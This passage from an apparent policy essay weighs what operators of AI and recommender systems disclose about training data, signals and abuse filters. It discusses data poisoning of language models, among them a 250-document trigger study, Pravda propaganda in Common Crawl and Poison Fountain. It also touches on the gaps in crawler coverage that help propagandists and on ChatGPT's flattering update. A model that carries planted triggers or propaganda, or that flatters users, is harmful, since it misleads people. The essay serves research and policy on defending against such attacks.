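| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | Pages without their text | Nothing |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' phone numbers |
| The English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages | Not testable, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 |

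The results show that state propaganda can get into a model's training data, but they don't show that Pravda's has. The volume of material was a poor guide to what the model could recite. It could recite one article with 17 copies, but nothing from a site with nearly 10,000 pages. Repeated copies of the same text are probably easier to memorise. A model might also absorb a story from many different articles without being able to recite any of them, which this test would not detect.

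A model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence may still describe the story as false when a user asks about the laboratories. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document study in support, but the trigger phrase in that study appeared almost nowhere in ordinary text, whereas training data includes a great deal about Ukraine from other sources. The prediction is more plausible for obscure claims and for languages with little reliable coverage.

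DFRLab says the only way to fix a poisoned model is to retrain it completely. That may be too pessimistic. Souly and colleagues weakened one trigger by training the model further on clean text, but nobody knows whether this would work against propaganda.

Common Crawl's openness helped both propagandists and researchers. Anyone can study how its crawler works and build pages to suit it, or search the archive for propaganda, as DFRLab did. DFRLab could not have done this audit on a company's private collection. It recommends that developers search such archives and remove the propaganda before training. But its report also helps propagandists, because it explains that the archive missed the text of most Glassbridge pages because they load it with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The operators could fix that quite easily.

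### Counting attempts in the wild

Hardly anyone has measured how common deliberate poisoning is. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November 2026, found that most actions against AI in the communities it studied targeted training data, mainly with software that disguises pictures. Only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning. In the Reddit group devoted to Poison Fountain, a few developers maintained the service while most members promoted it, discussed it or questioned it. In communities friendlier to AI, the most common criticism of such tools was doubt that they worked.

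AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group about data poisoning had attracted 46,000 followers since January. Following a group takes one click, so this figure doesn't show how many people have tried to poison training data. According to AdNews, such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but a search summary can repeat a false post it has just looked up even if no model has trained on that post.

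Commentators often confuse poisoned training data with false text that a chatbot finds on a live page. Schneier wrote about the hot-dog ranking under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but chatbots almost certainly found the ranking on a live page. Poisoned training data would affect a chatbot only after a developer had collected it, trained a new model on it and released that model, perhaps many months later. By then it would be hard to trace the change to a particular website.

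The delay also makes it hard to judge whether publishing the 250-document study did any harm. Poison Fountain has been running for less than a year, and none of these reports identifies a model that it damaged. Researchers could look for its material in Common Crawl month by month, as DFRLab did for Pravda, but they would have to recognise text that the service generates anew for each visitor. AI companies can also search their own collections, and they have more reason to do so now that they know how few documents might be enough to damage a model.

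## What should be disclosed, to whom and when

Souly and colleagues reported publicly that 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model, but they withheld their code and data. Operators face similar choices about their own systems. The table lists a suggested norm for each of the five levels of disclosure, based on what attackers and everyone else would gain.

| What the operator could disclose | What attackers gain | What users and auditors gain | Suggested norm |
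|---|---|---|---|
| That the system learns from the public | Confirmation that an attempt might work | A choice about what to share | Publish before collecting anything |
| Which signals it uses | Fewer wasted attempts | A chance to object to a bad signal, such as votes that reward flattery | Publish the main ones |
| How much each signal counts | More effect from each fake action | A way to check for favouritism | Publish once the rule can withstand gaming, and until then show auditors |
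| Which data it uses, and when it collects them | Places and times to plant false data | A way to trace poisoned data to particular models | Publish sources and past dates, but not exact future times |
| How it filters abuse | A way to test fakes before using them | A way to find honest people whom the filter has punished | Publish what counts as abuse and how often the filter is wrong, and show auditors the rest |

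Weights are the hardest case. Publishing them helps attackers little on a site where they can quickly work out the weights by testing, but much more on one that retrains slowly. Auditors need the weights in both cases. The operator can estimate the harm from transparency in advance, as the researchers in Kenya did, and shift weight away from easily faked signals before publishing anything.

For data, the important difference is between disclosing collection before it happens and disclosing it afterward. Someone who knows that a crawler will visit next Tuesday can plant a page on Monday. Disclosing in June that it visited in March doesn't help anyone plant a page for that visit, but it does help a researcher who finds poisoned pages from March work out which models may have read them.

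### Security's case against secrecy

Hall and colleagues think AI developers should learn from the security profession's long experience with secrecy. They argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, so secrecy can't stop a determined attacker from finding it. Publishing an attack puts pressure on the designers to repair the system and shows other designers what to avoid.

Many companies now invite this kind of scrutiny. In 1991 the encryption company RSA offered prizes for factoring large numbers like those its encryption relied on, and outsiders eventually claimed some of the prizes. Companies that once threatened researchers with lawyers now often pay them to report bugs, although Hall and colleagues say researchers still face legal threats.

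Technical disclosure can be useful even if most people can't understand it. People cross bridges without checking the engineers' calculations because certification and regulation give them reason to trust the result. Open scrutiny by experts can give people similar reason to trust software, and it matters most where they can't opt out, as when an algorithm helps to distribute welfare. Hall and colleagues call this approach security by transparency. It doesn't require anyone to publish every detail of a system.

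Only part of this argument applies to a system that anyone can help to train. The point about hidden flaws holds up well, since three teams independently noticed that people could rig Chatbot Arena. The promise of repair is less reliable, because if the weakness is that the system learns from public input, the only complete repair is to stop using that input.

The case for disclosure is weakest for metrics, the measures that a system tries to maximise, because people can game a measure they know about. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to favour keeping metrics secret, but they still see important benefits in disclosing them, because nobody can properly understand a system without knowing its metrics. They don't say how to weigh these benefits against the risk of gaming. The Kenyan experiment measured the accuracy lost to gaming, but no comparable experiment has measured how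 much critics improve a published rule.

Training data raise a different problem. Hall and colleagues point out that people can learn too little from an untrained model about how the trained one will behave, while publishing the training data may expose private information. Their main concern is privacy, but publishing the data can also help both poisoners, who try to insert false data, and people trying to detect them. X's open ratings let researchers build an attack on Community Notes that needs few resources, but journalists can search the same ratings for organised voting.

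Another of their recommendations suits learning systems better than either of these. Security engineers write threat models, which specify the attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to state just as precisely what their systems do not protect against, so that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the design covers it.

Suppose the invented video site lets 50 randomly chosen viewers decide by majority vote whether a video is spam. If one party controls 10% of all accounts, it will hold a majority of the 50 for about one video in 10 trillion. If it controls 40%, it will hold a majority for about one in 17. The site could publish both figures. Auditors would then know to check how many accounts one party could plausibly control, and attackers would learn mainly that a small operation is a waste of money.

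### The platforms' reply, and a middle position

Platforms reply that their defences against abuse lose their value once people know the details. Google's head of search told a court this about spam scores, Signal gave the same reason for hiding its spam code, and X withholds the prompts for its spam detectors. The experiments by Weeks and colleagues partly support this claim, since the operator's own filter still caught most of the insults that had been reworded to pass a public one.

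The reply justifies hiding the filter, but companies can also use it to hide facts that would embarrass them more than help a spammer. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders reading X's code can't judge whether security or trade secrecy justifies a particular gap. Someone has to see the missing part to decide whether X was right to leave it out.

The middle position is to publish the system's aims, signals and use of data, and to show thresholds and abuse filters only to vetted auditors. The video site might publish a notice like this:

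- We try to recommend videos that people are glad they watched.
- We learn from likes, replies and watching time, and from surveys that we send to randomly chosen viewers.
- We keep this information for a year and have retrained every month since January.
- We ignore activity that seems to come from fake accounts. Last year we wrongly ignored about 2% of honest users, and you can appeal here.

An attacker could learn nearly everything in the notice by testing the site for an afternoon. With the notice, critics can ask why watch time counts at all, and creators whose audiences have vanished know that a filter might be responsible. Auditors would also see how the site decides that an account is fake.

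Restricting access has its own weaknesses. Adding auditors should help find more bugs, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each auditor has a 1% chance of leaking the filter in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten auditors and 63% with 100. Auditors also need to have no stake in the results, unlike the Colombian officials who misused the poverty formula.

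An audit can also give a company undeserved credit. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that audits without concrete methods may amount to "audit-washing". They also cite the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, who argues that notices to users, government audits and data-sharing partnerships are not enough, and that the public also needs access to data. With that access, a creator who distrusts both the company and its auditors could at least count whose videos the site was recommending.

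### Delay, repair and restricted access

Delaying a disclosure works when the information loses its value to attackers faster than to critics. X publishes Community Notes ratings after 48 hours, but a note's status can still change for about two weeks. If X waited two weeks, attackers would see mostly ratings of notes they could no longer affect, but journalists would be less able to spot a campaign in progress. The delay also wouldn't stop an attacker who estimated a new note's scores from its wording, as Selvam and colleagues did.

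A delayed release is much more useful if it includes the dates when each version was in use. In March 2023 Musk said Twitter's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited has had only two substantive updates since its first release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025. They recommend publishing a new version whenever the deployed system changes. A company that feared gaming could publish each version a few months late, with its dates of use, and auditors could still match it to what people saw at the time.

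An operator can avoid this trade-off by fixing a flaw before disclosing it, as X did with the weakness in Community Notes. This works only if the operator knows about the flaw and can fix it.

If neither delay nor repair is enough, the operator can restrict access. Bekavac and Mayer list what an auditor of X's feed would need, including the ranking weights in use, a list of which parts of the code actually run, the prompts Grok uses to label posts, and Grok's performance on each kind of label. X could safely publish the performance figures, because a spammer gains almost nothing from learning that Grok wrongly labels 3% (an invented figure) of honest replies as spam, while the people affected gain a lot.

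An auditor couldn't reconstruct past decisions from prompts alone, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. Auditors also need the labels that X stored at the time. This is an argument for giving vetted researchers records as well as code.

Wikipedia combines private filters with public oversight. Its English-language edition uses edit filters, which check each edit before it is saved and can warn the editor or block the change. Many filters have public rules, but volunteers may hide the rules aimed at persistent vandals. Administrators and a small group of other trusted editors can read the hidden rules. Everyone else can see that these filters exist and read short descriptions of them, and people whose edits are blocked can report a mistake on a public page.

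The people who check Wikipedia's hidden filters get their access through a public process and have no product to sell. A company that chose and paid its own reviewers would keep the same secrecy without the same oversight. It could come closer to that oversight by letting a regulator or a university choose the reviewers.

### Reporting a flaw that the operator intended

Under full disclosure, researchers who find a flaw immediately tell everyone everything about it. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the operator privately, then tell the public after the operator has had time to fix it. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers generally prefer a graded process that ends in publication, though they still argue about how long the delay should be.

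It can be harder to know whom to tell about a flaw in an AI system. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised some of its training data. The model's developer, the data's owner and the people the data describe all have an interest in the flaw, but they may want different things. Poisoned data raise a similar problem, because many developers may have copied the same dataset without its maintainers knowing who they are.

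The timing should depend on who can repair the flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Whom to tell first | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in one system, such as a gap in a spam filter | The operator | After the repair, or at an agreed deadline |
| A weakness that many systems share, such as learning a trigger from a few hundred documents | The main developers and dataset maintainers | Once they have had time to add checks, starting with the finding and holding back working tools |
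| A design choice that the operator defends, such as lowering the reach of people whom others block | The operator, then the people it could harm | Once the operator has replied, together with its reasons |

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher delays publication so that the operator has time to fix the flaw. This doesn't work when the operator regards the flaw as a feature. Twitter called the effect of mass blocking a conscious design decision, so waiting longer would only have kept the targets of blocking campaigns from learning why their audience had disappeared.

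A researcher in this position can still ask the operator to make the attack harder to carry out. If the operator refuses, the researcher can publish the effect and the evidence for it but leave out the easiest way to produce it. Withholding the method helps little when anyone could guess it, as with blocking, but helps a lot when the attack depends on a particular sequence of actions. Bekavac and Mayer used a similar rule for their audit of X. They described each mechanism only as far as accountability required, and gave no advice on using it to reach more people.

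A public record of the disagreement also helps. Mitre's catalogue of software flaws kept its entry on Twitter but marked it as disputed, so readers could see the complaint and know that Twitter rejected it. Hall and colleagues mention that a government body could also act as an intermediary between researchers and companies.

These disclosure arrangements won't work if researchers are afraid to look for flaws. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary tests, and that developers have told some researchers to redact parts of their findings. A company that wants to hear about poisoning privately should promise not to suspend or sue people who test for it carefully. Testing a live system could itself poison it, so the company should ask researchers, as part of that promise, to use copies or harmless test data where they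 can.

### Ranking and recommendation law in the EU

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU wrote a version of the middle position into law in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the platform-to-business regulation. It protects companies that depend on online platforms and search engines to reach customers. It requires search engines to publish the main parameters of their ranking and the relative importance of each, in plain language and on a page that people can read without logging in.

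Search engines don't have to publish their algorithms or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. But under the regulation's preamble, they can't cite commercial interests to withhold the main ranking parameters. A search engine can therefore keep its spam thresholds secret, but it can't use a vague fear of gaming to avoid explaining what raises a site's ranking.

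The regulation treats timing similarly. Platforms must normally give businesses at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms, but they can skip the notice if they need to respond to an unforeseen and imminent danger from fraud, spam or another security risk. This gives honest businesses time to adapt to ordinary changes without warning spammers of an emergency defence.

This law may soon be repealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to many digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would repeal the platform-to-business regulation because the newer Digital Services Act has made parts of it redundant. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, writes that the repeal would cover most of the regulation.

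The title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document from June, still included the repeal. Member states agreed their position on October 21, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiation with the Parliament comes next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The regulation remains in force unless those negotiations end in a repeal.

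A repeal would affect other laws too. In *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, Göhsl (2026) explains that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main competition law for large platforms, takes its definition of a search engine from the regulation. Göhsl also doubts that the definition covers chatbots that answer questions without referring to any websites. If it doesn't, the duty to explain ranking may not cover some of the services that are replacing ordinary search.

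The Digital Services Act would remain. Bekavac and Mayer summarise its main rules on recommendations:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language.
- Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of a very large platform's design and logic.
- Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to private data that they need to study risks to society.

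Article 27 applies to online platforms and doesn't mention search engines, so fully repealing the older regulation could remove the clearest public duty on Google to explain its ranking. Article 27 also lacks that regulation's explicit exemption for information that would help manipulators, but a platform can comply by giving a general description, which would rarely help manipulators much.

Article 40 is the closest thing in law to restricted access for auditors. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure and willing to publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that a request would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information, but must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The regulator decides whether the objection is good enough, which is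 better than letting the platform refuse on its own authority.

It is less clear whether researchers can use Article 40 to obtain a platform's code. Bekavac and Mayer note that the act doesn't mention source code, though Article 40 doesn't exclude it. What researchers find in the code could affect a platform's legal responsibility, because EU and US law protect platforms from some liability for what users post, but not necessarily for the platforms' own design decisions.

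### Laws and codes on how AI systems learn

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. If these systems keep learning after release, their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the act calls feedback loops. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Neither duty requires developers to tell the public how they protect the system.

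The duties have not yet taken effect. On June 16, the European Parliament (2026) approved a law to simplify the AI Act, which was published in July. Rijo reports that the law postponed the rules for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by safety law to August 2028. Ordinary recommendation feeds and general chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

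The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template for the summary, developers state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it or with their other services, and when their crawlers collected web pages. They also list the websites that supplied the most content, which for large companies means the top 10% of sites.

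A poisoner could use that list to choose where to publish. Most of the listed sites will be too large or expensive to buy, unlike the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues found. Some may let anyone post, but an attacker could guess most of those without the list. Website owners and researchers have no other easy way to learn what a company has collected, so the summary probably helps them more than it helps attackers.

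California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, similarly requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, when the data was collected, and whether collection is ongoing. An attacker could learn from this that there is still time to add data, but developers don't have to disclose the date of the next collection. The law also exempts systems whose only purpose is to protect security and integrity, which should cover some tools for detecting abuse.

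The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, asks operators to tell users whether their data will be used for retraining. It also asks developers to publish a policy for receiving reports of security flaws.

The code is particularly useful on poisoning. It recommends that developers record the address of each web page they collect and when they collected it, so that they can check their data if someone reports a poisoned page. This record makes public reports more useful even if it is kept private. If DFRLab published a list of propaganda pages, for example, a developer with good records could find any it had collected in an afternoon, without revealing anything to the propagandists.

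None of these laws and codes requires an operator to publish its abuse filters. They mostly call for disclosure of aims, main signals and data, though the EU's arrangements give regulators and researchers deeper access to the system. The remaining gap is in the disclosure of weights. The platform-to-business regulation requires companies to state the relative importance of the main parameters, but they can probably do so in words, without giving numbers that anyone could test.

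### What AI developers tell their users

By 2025 the main chatbot companies were fairly open about whether they learned from users. OpenAI said on its help pages that it could train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. It added that if a user rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it might train on the whole conversation even if that user had opted out. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats with Claude if they allowed it, and would keep those chats for up to five years. Google told users of its Gemini app that human reviewers might read some of their conversations.

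The companies wrote these notices mainly for people worried about privacy. Users can learn from them that a vote may be used in training, but not how much it counts, how the company detects dishonest voters, or when the next version will be trained on it. The attack that Hillel and colleagues simulated requires knowing only that votes may be used in training.

Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers scored 13 companies out of 100. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because the criteria were tougher and the set of companies was different. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than is usual, but IBM sells mainly to businesses and has less reason than a popular chatbot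 company to worry about organised voting by strangers.

The index measures how much companies disclose, not how well they choose what to disclose. A company could gain points for disclosing facts that help nobody outside it, or lose points for withholding a filter that it has good reason to hide. For a chatbot that learns from votes, one of the most useful disclosures would be a short note with each release on whether votes had more influence than before and how the company had tested the effect. OpenAI published such an account in May 2025, but only after withdrawing the update that made ChatGPT flatter people.
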